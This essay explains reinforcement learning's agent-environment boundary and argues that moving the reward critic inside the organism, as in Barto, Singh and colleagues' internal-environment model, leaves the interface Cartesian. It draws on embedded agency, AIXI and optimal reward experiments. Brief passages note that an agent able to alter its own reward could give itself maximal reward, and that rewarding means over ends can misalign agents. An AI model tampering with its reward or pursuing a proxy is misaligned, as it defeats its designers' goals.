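# Why putting the critic inside the organism leaves the agent-environment interface Cartesian

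## The agent, the environment and the line between them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which systems improve by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called reward. Its standard model consists of an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which returns a new situation and a reward after each decision. From 2004, Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and colleagues redrew this model for animals and robots to explain motivation. They placed the source of reward in an "internal environment", inside the organism but outside the component that learns and decides. The redrawn model also bears on a separate problem. Reinforcement learning describes an agent as separate from the world it acts on, but real animals and machines are parts of the world. Does placing the source of reward inside the organism remove that separation?

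### The loop

In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the interaction as a loop in discrete steps. At step t, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, Sₜ, and uses it to choose an action, Aₜ. One step later, it receives a numerical reward, Rₜ₊₁, and a new state, Sₜ₊₁. The steps need not last equal amounts of time. An action can be as small as setting the voltage on a motor or as large as deciding whether to go to graduate school.

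One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot has sensors, an arm, a navigation system and a battery. The RL agent is only the component that decides how to look for cans, so the battery is part of the environment even though it is inside the robot's body. The only state the agent receives is the battery's charge, high or low. When the charge is high, the robot can search or wait for someone to bring a can. When it is low, the robot can also go back to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, and if the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3. Suppose a search on low charge drains the battery half the time and otherwise brings in two cans on average. The expected immediate reward for searching is then 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, lower than the 0 for recharging.

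A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent interacting with an environment. In a finite MDP, a single function, p(s′, r | s, a), fully specifies the environment's behaviour. It gives the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the current state must include everything about the past that affects the future. The agent's half of the model is its policy, π(a | s), the probability that it chooses action a in state s.

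The agent's objective is to maximise the expected return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards still to come. Where the interaction has no natural end this sum can be infinite, so the usual definition shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With a discount factor γ below 1, a constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts. Kevin Murphy, in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), points out that discounting also encourages the agent to reach rewards sooner. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen.

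A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy: v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]. Value and reward can differ a good deal. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent moves at random on a five-by-five grid, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. Any move from square A gives a reward of 10 but takes the agent to the bottom edge, where it will probably bump into the wall, so the value of A is only 8.8. Any move from square B gives a reward of 5 and takes the agent to a better square, so the value of B is 5.3. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, by which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Many learning algorithms use this equation to correct their estimate for one state from their estimate for the next.

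Often the agent cannot observe the whole state. A robot in a maze that sees a door may be standing in front of any of several doors. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the environment has a hidden state, and the agent receives only an observation that depends on it, perhaps with noise. The agent therefore has to keep a summary of what it has observed. The ideal summary is a belief state, a probability for every possible hidden state, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule after each observation. Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable". An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the observation reveals the state. A POMDP keeps the same division between agent and environment.

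### The critic and the adaptive critic

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) calls the process that computes the reward signal the "critic". The critic takes the environment's state, and sometimes the agent's action, and outputs a number. Barto prefers "critic" to "teacher" because a teacher, in machine learning, would supply the correct action, whereas a critic only scores the action the agent took. In the standard picture, the critic is part of the environment.

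Many RL agents also contain an adaptive critic, which is different from the critic despite the similar name. The adaptive critic learns to predict return. When an action raises the prediction, the rise acts as a reward, so the agent can learn before a long task ends. For example, an early backgammon move that sets up a much later win can earn credit immediately. Barto compares this to secondary reinforcement in animals, in which a stimulus that has regularly preceded food becomes rewarding itself. Writers on "actor–critic" algorithms usually shorten "adaptive critic" to "critic". In those algorithms, the primary reward signal still comes from outside the agent.

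Barto also distinguishes the RL agent from the animal or robot that contains it, and the reward signal from the reward. The agent is the component that handles reward-based learning. A reward is an object in the world, such as food, while the reward signal corresponds to the output of the brain's reward system.

### Where the line goes

Sutton and Barto draw the boundary with a general rule that "anything that cannot be changed arbitrarily by the agent" belongs to its environment. By this rule, an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs are outside the agent, and so are a robot's motors. The rule is about control, not knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still face a hard problem, just as a person may understand how a Rubik's cube turns and be unable to solve it.

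They apply the rule especially firmly to reward. They accept that the bodies of animals and robots presumably compute reward internally, but they still place that computation outside the agent. They reason that reward defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. If it could, it could assign itself the highest possible reward, and there would be no problem left to solve. The textbook convention thus already allowed for reward that arises inside the body.

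The rule otherwise leaves a lot of freedom in where to draw the boundary. In an exercise on driving, Sutton and Barto ask whether the driver's actions are movements of the steering wheel and pedals, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of destination, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer. They give no such reason. In practice, the designer sets the boundary by choosing the states, actions and rewards. A complicated robot may contain several agents, each with its own boundary, and one agent's decisions may form part of the state another receives.

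Reward can be computed in either the agent or the environment. Murphy's survey includes a diagram in which the agent computes rewards by comparing its own state with its goal, and a few pages later an MDP in which the environment sends them. A designer can move the reward computation from one to the other without removing the division between them.

Wherever the line falls, there is still an interface, a fixed set of channels between the two sides. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines it minimally as a pair of finite sets, one of actions and one of observations, each with at least two members. An agent is any function from the history of exchanges to a probability distribution over actions, and an environment is any function from that history to a probability distribution over observations. The two functions exchange only actions and observations. The definitions are symmetrical,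 so swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment.

Researchers have studied the environment much more closely than the agent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the field has a standard mathematical model of the environment but none of the agent. It argues that this makes it hard even to pose general questions about the boundary between them, or about agents inside their environments.

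### Alexei and Emmy

In a "Cartesian" or "dualistic" model, the agent is outside the environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels. The first name refers to Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), treats the assumption as accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, which would explain why it is so common in AI research. It is often false for agents in the real world, because the environment contains them and carries out their computation. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) singles out one part of the dualist assumption, that events in the environment cannot overwrite the agent's policy, although the agent's actions can adapt to what it observes.

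*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the best-known account of the difference, using two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself. The game cannot alter his brain, and he can treat himself as an indivisible atom.

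Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no function into which she can feed different actions to compare the results, because her choice is itself a fact about the world. She is smaller than the world and cannot store a full model of it. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts with a collection of complete hypotheses and rules them out, but Emmy cannot hold even one. She can improve or damage herself, and some process within her may start to work against her goals.

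Demski and Garrabrant use a small calculation to show why choice becomes a problem for Emmy. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. To compare her options in the usual way, she needs the probability of each outcome given each action, P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action). For the five-dollar bill this is 0/0, which is undefined, so she can't make the comparison. Alexei avoids this problem because his model of the game doesn't have to predict his own decision.

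### AIXI

Alexei's exact counterpart in theory is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating its observations and rewards. It weights these programs by length, with each additional bit halving the weight. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, AIXI learns by discarding every program inconsistent with its history. At each step it works out the total reward that each surviving program would return for its possible future actions, averages these totals by weight and takes the action with the highest expected total.

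AIXI is optimal on average, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains. No other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. But AIXI itself is not computable. Every world it considers is a program, so none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than its environment.

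The exclusion limits where some of the theory's guarantees apply. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers a world that contains a second AIXI. This world is outside the class of environments that the first AIXI considers, so guarantees that assume the true environment is in the class no longer apply. Hutter's 2012 paper calls AIXI an agent "embedded" in an unknown environment, but only in the sense that the two interact. AIXI is not embedded in Demski and Garrabrant's sense, and is the pure Cartesian case.

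### Four features of an embedded agent

Demski and Garrabrant list four features that separate agents like Emmy from agents like Alexei. Embedded agents:

- have no well-defined input and output channels
- are smaller than their environment, and so cannot contain a complete model of it
- can reason about themselves and improve themselves
- consist of parts similar to those of the environment.

These four tests apply to the internal environment of Barto, Singh and colleagues, and to the later models that aim to place the agent inside its world. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four as separate categories. For example, an agent can improve itself because it consists of parts. An environment much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, making it unclear which outputs are the agent's own.

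## How the internal environment redraws the loop

Barto, Singh and Chentanez introduced the internal environment in 2004 with a two-panel figure in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*. Panel A shows the standard loop and panel B shows their version. The same figure appears in a companion paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004), and in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Barto and Şimşek, 2005).

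### The figure, box by box

Panel A has one box for the agent and another for the environment, which contains the critic. Panel B splits the environment into two boxes. The external environment, at the top, is the world outside the body. The internal environment, in the middle, now contains the critic. The agent, at the bottom, connects only to the internal environment, sending it decisions and receiving states and rewards from it. The internal environment sends actions to the external environment and receives sensations from it. A shaded box labelled "Organism" surrounds the agent and the internal environment.

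The edge of the shaded box represents the skin, which actions and sensations cross. The box around the critic separates the computation of reward from the rest of the body, such as muscles and hunger. The box around the agent marks the agent-environment interface, which decisions, states and rewards cross. No arrow runs directly from the external environment to the agent. Even a pat on the head or a word of praise is only a stimulus, which the internal environment converts into a reward signal.

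In a 2010 article that shares its main title, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, with the companion paper, Singh, Lewis and colleagues changed "Agent" to "RL Agent" and "Rewards" to "Reward Signals" in panel B. They also explained why the agent's output was labeled "Decisions". An animal's muscles, which are part of its internal environment, produce the actions that affect the outside world. The RL agent only decides to move in a certain way.

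| Standard loop | 2004 and 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | RL Agent |
| Actions, from agent to environment | Decisions, from agent to internal environment; actions, from internal to external environment | Same as 2004 |
| States, from environment to agent | Sensations, from external to internal environment; states, from internal environment to agent | Same as 2004 |
| Rewards | Rewards | Reward Signals |
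| Critic in the environment | Critic in the internal environment | Same as 2004 |

A decision need not lead to a movement. Barto mentions that an RL agent might act on its internal environment by secreting a hormone or adjusting a processing parameter. Reward signals can also start inside the body, for example when a person recalls a pleasant memory. A full cycle of the loop can therefore take place inside the body.

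### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

Barto and his colleagues redrew the loop to settle a question about motivation. Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when a person acts for a separate outcome, such as a prize or salary, and intrinsic when the person acts for the activity itself. The term "intrinsic motivation" goes back to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow on rhesus monkeys that worked at mechanical puzzles for hours without a food reward.

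Clark Hull's drive theory, the leading theory of the time, had trouble explaining behaviour like this. Hull held that all behaviour serves to reduce bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, either directly or through learned associations. Yet hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and would cross an electrified grid to do so. Learned associations could not easily account for this. A stimulus that is rewarding only because it has accompanied food loses its effect unless food keeps accompanying it, while the opportunity to explore stays rewarding.

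In reinforcement learning, the reward signal comes from outside the agent, but it need not come from outside the organism. An animal's brain computes its reward signals from information about external events, the state of the body and what the animal remembers. Barto therefore considers it a mistake, though a common one, to think that reinforcement learning allows only extrinsic motivation. People think this because an RL agent has a separate input for reward, so whatever it does, it appears to be working for something that comes from outside.

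This answers the objection, but it also means that we can no longer distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic motivation by where the reward signal is generated. If the organism generates every reward signal internally, then, as Barto and colleagues put it in 2004, "all reward is intrinsic". What psychologists call extrinsic reward becomes intrinsic reward that an external event triggers directly.

Barto considers distinguishing reward signals by what triggers them instead, so that external events trigger extrinsic signals and purely internal activity triggers intrinsic ones. This does not work either, because the monkeys' interest depended partly on the puzzles, which were outside them, and the appeal of food depends on how hungry the animal is. Drinking when thirsty also involves both environments. Singh and colleagues conclude that the line between the internal and external environments does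 not help separate intrinsic from extrinsic motivation.

Barto and Şimşek define extrinsic reward as the output of a reward function written for a particular problem, such as winning at backgammon, and intrinsic reward as the output of one that helps with a wide class of problems, for example by rewarding efficient exploration. By 2010, Singh and colleagues had replaced this distinction with a continuum based on how directly a rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success. They explored this continuum by searching for good reward functions.

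The redrawing also had an engineering reason. A designer usually writes a new reward function for every problem, which in effect gives the machine a new motivational system each time. Animals keep the same motivational system from one problem to the next. Chentanez and colleagues put the machine's motivational system in the internal environment and argue that designers should not have to rebuild it for each task.

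### The state in two parts

Barto writes the state as a pair, s = (sᵢ, sₑ). The internal part, sᵢ, might include blood sugar, arousal and hormone levels. The external part, sₑ, describes the world outside the organism. Each part can be a long list of values, and the critic's output can depend on both parts.

The idea roughly follows the psychologist Dalbir Bindra's theory of motivation, in which an internal state and the attractiveness of an object combine as if by multiplication, so there is no motive if either is zero. For example, an animal is motivated to eat only if it has an appetite and there is food.

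One of Barto's examples, a 1971 experiment by Mollenauer, shows why the internal part of the environment is needed. Rats trained to run along an alley to food ran faster if they had trained hungry than if they had trained well fed. A third group trained hungry and then ran the alley well fed. These rats slowed down at once, before they could discover that the food was now worth less to them.

Splitting the state lets a policy give different decisions for "hungry, in the alley" and "well fed, in the alley", but that explains only part of this result. A learner that keeps a separate value for each state would have no experience of being well fed in the alley, and so no reason to slow down immediately. To do so, it would also need some knowledge of how hunger affects reward. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes an agent with partial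 knowledge of this kind. The agent knows how its internal state changes and which internal states it prefers, but has to learn about the outside world. Similarly, people can predict when they will be hungry even in a town where they do not know the restaurants.

The split leaves the mathematics as it was. To see why, follow one decision around panel B. The RL agent makes a decision d, and the internal environment turns it into a movement m, which may depend on the state of the body. The external state then changes to sₑ′ with probability pₑ(sₑ′ | sₑ, m). The internal state changes to sᵢ′ with probability pᵢ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, d, sₑ′), because it depends on what the organism senses. Finally, the critic outputs a reward signal r with some probability c, which may depend on any of these quantities. If m is a fixed function of sᵢ and d, multiplying the three probabilities gives

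p(s′, r | s, d) = pₑ(sₑ′ | sₑ, m) × pᵢ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, d, sₑ′) × c(r | s, d, s′)

This is the function that specifies the environment in any finite Markov decision process. The Bellman equation therefore applies as before. For the best possible policy, *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives it in the following form, where the sum runs over all next states and reward signals:

v*(s) = max over d of Σ p(s′, r | s, d) [r + γv*(s′)]

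This equation doesn't depend on which parts of s are inside the organism. The textbook's can-collecting robot is already an extreme case, because its only state is battery charge, so s has an internal part, sᵢ, but no external part, sₑ.

The result is an ordinary MDP as long as s includes everything that affects the next state and the next reward signal. This condition is easy to satisfy for hunger but harder for curiosity. In a simulated playroom, Chentanez and colleagues gave their agent an intrinsic reward for surprising events, such as a light coming on. The reward was a constant times 1 minus the probability that the agent's learned model had assigned to the event. If the model gave the light a probability of 0.2, the reward was 0.8 times the constant. Once the model had improved and gave it 0.9, the reward fell to 0.1 times the constant, although the room looked the same.

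The reward for surprise therefore depends on the agent's learned predictions as well as its sensor readings, so it is a fixed function of the state only if sᵢ includes both. Barto does count memories, beliefs and knowledge as parts of the internal environment's state. But the playroom agent learned its values for states made up of sensor readings, so the reward for the same state and action changed as its predictions improved. The agent grew "bored" and moved on to other things, as its designers wanted, but it was not solving a fixed MDP over those states.

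### A hungry animal

We can use a small example to check what happens when the critic moves. An animal is either hungry or sated, and food is always available. If it eats while hungry, it becomes sated and gets a reward signal of 1. If it rests while hungry, it stays hungry and gets 0. When sated, it gets 0 and becomes hungry at the next step, whatever it does. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The Bellman equation gives one line for each state:

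V(sated) = 0 + 0.9 × V(hungry)

V(hungry) = the larger of 1 + 0.9 × V(sated), for eating, and 0 + 0.9 × V(hungry), for resting

Suppose eating is better than resting when the animal is hungry. Substituting the first line into the second gives V(hungry) = 1 + 0.81 × V(hungry), so V(hungry) = 1/0.19 = 5.26. V(sated) is then 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. Resting for one step and then eating would be worth 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74, which is less than 5.26, so the animal should eat whenever it is hungry. It then gets a reward signal of 1 at every other step.

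The critic could instead be a trainer outside the animal. Whenever the animal eats while hungry, the trainer presses a button that sends a 1 to the animal's RL agent. At every other step, the trainer sends a 0. The animal's states are hungry and sated, its decisions are to eat or rest, and the two equations are the ones above, so the values are again 5.26 and 4.74.

Next, we replace the trainer with a circuit in the animal's brain. The circuit sends the RL agent a 1 when it detects that hunger has fallen and a 0 otherwise. The critic is now inside the animal, but the transitions and reward signals are the same, so the values are again 5.26 and 4.74.

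Learning does not change either. Singh and colleagues use Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r + γ times the highest estimate for the next state. Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and the algorithm always moves halfway. The first meal raises the estimate for eating to 0.5. The next step, taken while sated, raises the estimate for being sated to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The second meal then raises the estimate for eating to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.225), or about 0.85. Each update uses the state, the action, the reward signal and the next state, but not the location of the critic.

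A less reliable critic would lower the values by the same amount whether it was inside or outside the organism. If the trainer or the brain circuit fails to reward one meal in ten, the expected reward signal for eating falls to 0.9, and the values fall to 4.74 and 4.26.

The external part of the state never varies in this example because there is always food. Suppose instead that the animal's bowl contains food at a random half of all steps, and that the animal can see whether it does. There are now four states, since the animal is either hungry or sated and the bowl is either full or empty. Being hungry in front of a full bowl is worth 3.79, and the other three states are each worth 3.10. Only hunger and food together raise the value, as in Bindra's account, and the ordinary Bellman equation is enough to produce this result.

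Singh and colleagues ran a larger simulation with the same basic cycle. Their agent moved around a six-by-six grid with two boxes that could contain food. It was sated for one step after eating and hungry at all other times. At each step it observed its two coordinates, the status of each box, whether there was food on its square, and its own hunger. Of these six observations, only hunger was internal, but the agent received them all in the same way and learned from them with ordinary Q-learning.

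### A critic that reads the body

More recent work uses the split state in the same way. Yoshida and colleagues define reward through a "drive", the distance between the body's current internal state and its ideal one. The reward for an event is how much it reduces the drive. Suppose the internal state is a single number and a meal supplies two units of food. An animal that is three units short ends up one unit short, so the reward is 2. An animal that is one unit short ends up one unit over, so the reward is 0. An animal already at its ideal state ends up two units over, so the reward is −2.

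An agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the ideal state over time. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on. The discounted sum of the rewards is (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …, and collecting terms turns it into

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Because D₀ is fixed, maximizing reward means minimizing the later deviations. This argument holds only if γ is below 1. If γ were 1, the factor in front of the deviations would be zero, and a long period of starvation would not reduce the total reward as long as the animal ate in the end.

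In the hungry-animal example, this critic would still give 1 for eating but would give −1 for becoming hungry again. The values change to 0.53 for hungry and −0.53 for sated. Eating is still the best decision, but changing what the critic computes has altered the values, which stayed the same when only its location changed.

Yoshida and colleagues write that defining reward this way lets researchers use the many existing RL algorithms. They describe the full state space as the product of an internal space and an external one, each with its own dynamics. The two interact through resources such as food and water. They advise readers not to take "internal" and "external" too literally, because the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to define.

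Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, applies a similar design to artificial agents. The internal variables might be a machine's energy, temperature or mechanical strain. They change at each step depending on their current values, the external state and the agent's action. The total reward is the task reward minus a weighted penalty for letting these variables leave their preferred ranges, so it again depends on both the internal and external state. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may stop success at the task from making up for serious internal instability. But subtraction alone can't ensure that, since a large enough task reward will outweigh any fixed penalty.

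Candia-Rivera also lets the internal variables influence decisions directly. In one version a machine in poor condition explores less, and in another it explores more. This goes further than adding a term to the reward, but it still fits the standard definition of a policy, because the probability of each action depends on the current state, which now includes the machine's condition.

### Which line the critic crossed

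The researchers who redrew the loop openly said that they had changed little. In 2004, Barto and colleagues said that panel B came from "adding structure rather than changing it". Singh and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the refinements "do not materially change the RL framework" and only make it less abstract and harder to misunderstand. Barto's 2012 chapter likewise treats the RL agent as only one component of the animal or robot.

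In the 2010 article, Singh and colleagues note in passing that the agent "is part of its environment". They use "agent" here in a wider sense than in the figure, for something whose own internal environment computes its state. This agent is close to what the figure calls the organism, so the remark is weaker support for an embedded agent than it seems on its own. The article's mathematics also keeps agent and environment separate. It draws an environment at random from a set of possible environments, pairs it with an agent that is the same for all of them, and records the history that the pair produces.

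The mathematics does not depend on where the organism's skin is. Barto relies on a common-sense idea of where an organism ends and acknowledges that this boundary may be hard to define. If a robot carried its battery in a detachable trailer, it would be hard to say whether the battery belongs to sᵢ or sₑ, but the answer would not affect any value or decision. Moving the RL agent's boundary can have larger effects, including changes to its value functions.

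In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022), Sutton, Barto's co-author on the textbook, looks for terms that psychology, economics, control theory and AI could share. Psychologists traditionally speak of an organism that receives stimuli from its environment and sends back responses. Sutton prefers "agent" because he thinks calling the decision maker an organism would make it harder to think of it as a machine. He calls everything that is not the agent the "world".

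This is consistent with panel B, where "Organism" labels the larger box rather than the decision maker. It also avoids a confusion that the psychologists' usage can cause. If the decision maker is the organism, its boundary is the skin and a critic inside the skin is part of it, even though the same critic is outside the RL agent. Like the textbook, Sutton places the critic outside the agent because the agent does not directly control it.

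Other components can go on either side of the interface. In Singh and colleagues' scheme, the internal environment computes the state and passes it to the RL agent. Sutton's agent includes a perception component that builds the state from observations and past actions. An animal's visual system might therefore belong to the environment in the first scheme and partly to the agent in the second, though both schemes keep the critic in the environment.

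The critic is part of the environment in both panels. The textbook already described reward as computed inside the body, so the critic changed place only for readers who had taken "environment" to mean the world outside the body. For them, it moved into the body but stayed on the environment's side of the agent-environment interface. The RL agent in panel B still has one output channel, for its decisions, and two input channels, for states and reward signals.

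## Where the reward signal comes from

Redrawing the loop to put the critic inside the organism does not explain why the critic rewards some things and not others. Singh and colleagues looked to evolution for the answer, and in 2010 they tested the idea by searching for reward functions that helped simulated agents succeed. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that almost any reward signal could lead to intelligence if the environment is rich enough. Another starting point, suggested by embedded agency, is that the critic is a physical process in the same world as the learner, whatever it rewards.

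### The optimal reward framework

In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) warns that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if a person has to write a reward function for every new environment.

Singh and colleagues treat the choice of reward function as a search. They separate the reward function, which guides an agent from step to step, from a fitness function, F, which scores its whole life. In nature, fitness might be the number of offspring. For an agent A, they define the optimal reward function as

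r*(A) = argmax over r in R(A) of E[F(h)], where E ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩

Here R(A) is the set of reward functions that the agent's architecture can represent, and P is a probability distribution over environments. To score a candidate r, we draw an environment E from P and run the agent in it for one lifetime with r as its reward function. This produces a history h, the full record of what the agent observed and did, which F maps to a number. We average this number over many lifetimes and environments. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average.

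Suppose an agent with one candidate reward function eats 10 meals in one environment and none in another, while an agent with a second candidate eats 7 in each. If the two environments are equally common, the second reward function is better, with an average of 7 meals to the first's 5. If 90% of environments were like the one with 10 meals, the first would be better, with an average of 9 meals to 7. The best reward function therefore depends on the environments an agent is likely to meet. It also depends on the agent, because a different learner would produce different histories from the same reward function.

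The framework contains one search inside another. In the inner search, the agent looks for a good policy during its lifetime, with a fixed reward function. The outer search compares whole lifetimes under different reward functions. Singh and colleagues expected the reward function to capture what all the environments have in common, and the learned values to capture what is particular to one of them.

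An obvious candidate is the "fitness-based" reward function, which gives a reward whenever fitness rises. Since R(A) must include it, the optimal reward function by definition does at least as well. Singh and colleagues ran experiments to see how much better another reward function could do and which behaviour it would reward.

### Boxes

The first experiment used the six-by-six grid with two boxes. Barriers divide the grid into four rooms, and the boxes stand in two of the four corners, which gives six possible environments. A closed box always contains live prey. When the agent opens a box, the box stays half-open for one step, and the prey escapes unless the agent eats it on that step. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness.

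The candidate reward functions gave a value between −1 and 1 to each of seven combinations of hunger and box status, and ignored the agent's location. Singh and colleagues tested about 54,000 of them, each with several settings of the Q-learning step size and exploration rate, and recorded the best average fitness for each function.

The search had two conditions. In the "constant" condition, an agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the "step" condition, it lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness.

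| State | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
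| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Both of the best reward functions favour opening boxes. In the constant condition, a hungry agent gets a positive reward as soon as a box is half-open, before it has eaten anything. In the step condition, the reward for a half-open box is slightly negative but 0.04 higher than the reward for any other hungry state.

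An agent can learn from that small difference. The discount factor is 0.99, so an agent that never opens a box and gets −0.05 at every step has a return of −5. One that opens a box every ten steps has a return about 0.4 higher. Under the fitness-based reward, both agents would get −0.01 at every step of the foodless period, so neither would have a reason to go near a box. The agent with the best reward function spends this period learning the way to the boxes and opening them, so it can start eating as soon as the food arrives.

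It also learns to run back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter, so an agent eats more if it doesn't wait. The agent with the fitness-based reward mostly waits near one box until it closes.

Part of the benefit comes from how Q-learning works. The agent's estimates all start within 0.001 of zero. If being hungry gives a small negative reward, the estimate for any action the agent tries soon falls below zero. Untried actions then look better, so the agent tries them. Even the best fitness-based reward function relies on this effect. A simpler version that gives exactly 0 for hunger did much worse, presumably because it can't encourage exploration this way.

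The experiment is weaker evidence that evolution would invent a reward for play, because Singh and colleagues had built in two opportunities for the search to find one. They included box status in the candidate reward functions so that these could encourage playing with boxes, and they chose the closing probability of 0.1 so that running between the boxes would beat waiting. The result is still informative, because the search could have selected a reward function that used neither opportunity.

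A reward for opening boxes also goes against a rule in Sutton and Barto's textbook, which tells designers to reward what they want the agent to achieve, not a way of achieving it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, raise the same concern about reward functions that mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. The Boxes search found some reward functions whose agents kept both boxes open more of the time than agents with the best reward function did, but didn't stop to eat. Singh and colleagues still consider the textbook rule good advice for a person writing a reward function by intuition. Their search could break the rule safely because it scored every candidate by the number of meals the agent ate.

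### Foraging

In the second experiment, the agent is a bird on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and one of the dead ends has a worm. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when they are both on the same square. A lifetime lasts 10,000 steps, and fitness is the number of worms eaten.

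The candidate reward functions had two parts:

r = β₁ × (1 if sated, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

The number c is how many steps have passed since the bird last took the same action in the same state. If it did so on the previous step, c is 1 and the second part is 0. The fraction is 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred. A positive β₂ rewards the bird for doing what it has not done recently. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, the reward depends only on fitness. With both at 0, the bird moves at random. Singh and colleagues averaged the results over 200 randomly drawn environments.

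| Reward function | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (not done recently) | Mean worms per lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |

With the best reward function, the bird gets a worm about every 24 steps, compared with about every 165 steps when it moves randomly. A bird rewarded only for eating usually finds one worm and then gets stuck, because its model of the grid leads it to expect food where it found food before. It does far worse than a bird with no reward at all.

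The bird needs to check the corridors in turn, but it observes only its position, its hunger and whether it is on a worm, so it can't tell which corridors it has just checked. The count c supplies some of the missing information. Singh and colleagues describe c as something the internal environment tracks, and the critic passes it on through the reward signal. The bird's model still makes the same mistaken predictions about food, but the reward for actions it has not taken recently is large enough to outweigh them. Eating still needs its own reward, because without one the bird would eat a worm only because eating was an action it had not taken recently.

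In this result, the internal environment holds a memory that the learner lacks, which is a more important role than carrying hunger. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why curiosity and surprise so often depend on the organism's internal state. An animal may meet many external environments, but its internal environment stays much the same, so evolution can build rewards around it.

### Rewards for a limited agent

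The Foraging bird benefits from an unusual reward because of its unusual handicap. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that this holds generally. Designers normally give an agent their own goal as its reward, but they show that a limited agent may serve that goal better with a different reward, and that the best reward depends on the limitation.

They tested this by varying how many steps ahead the bird could plan. In this version, the bird could see the worm and never needed to plan more than eight steps ahead to reach it. At a planning depth of 0, it acted at random under any reward function. At a depth of 8 or more, it already behaved optimally with a reward for eating. At depths in between, adding a reward for neglected actions helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two or more extra steps of planning.

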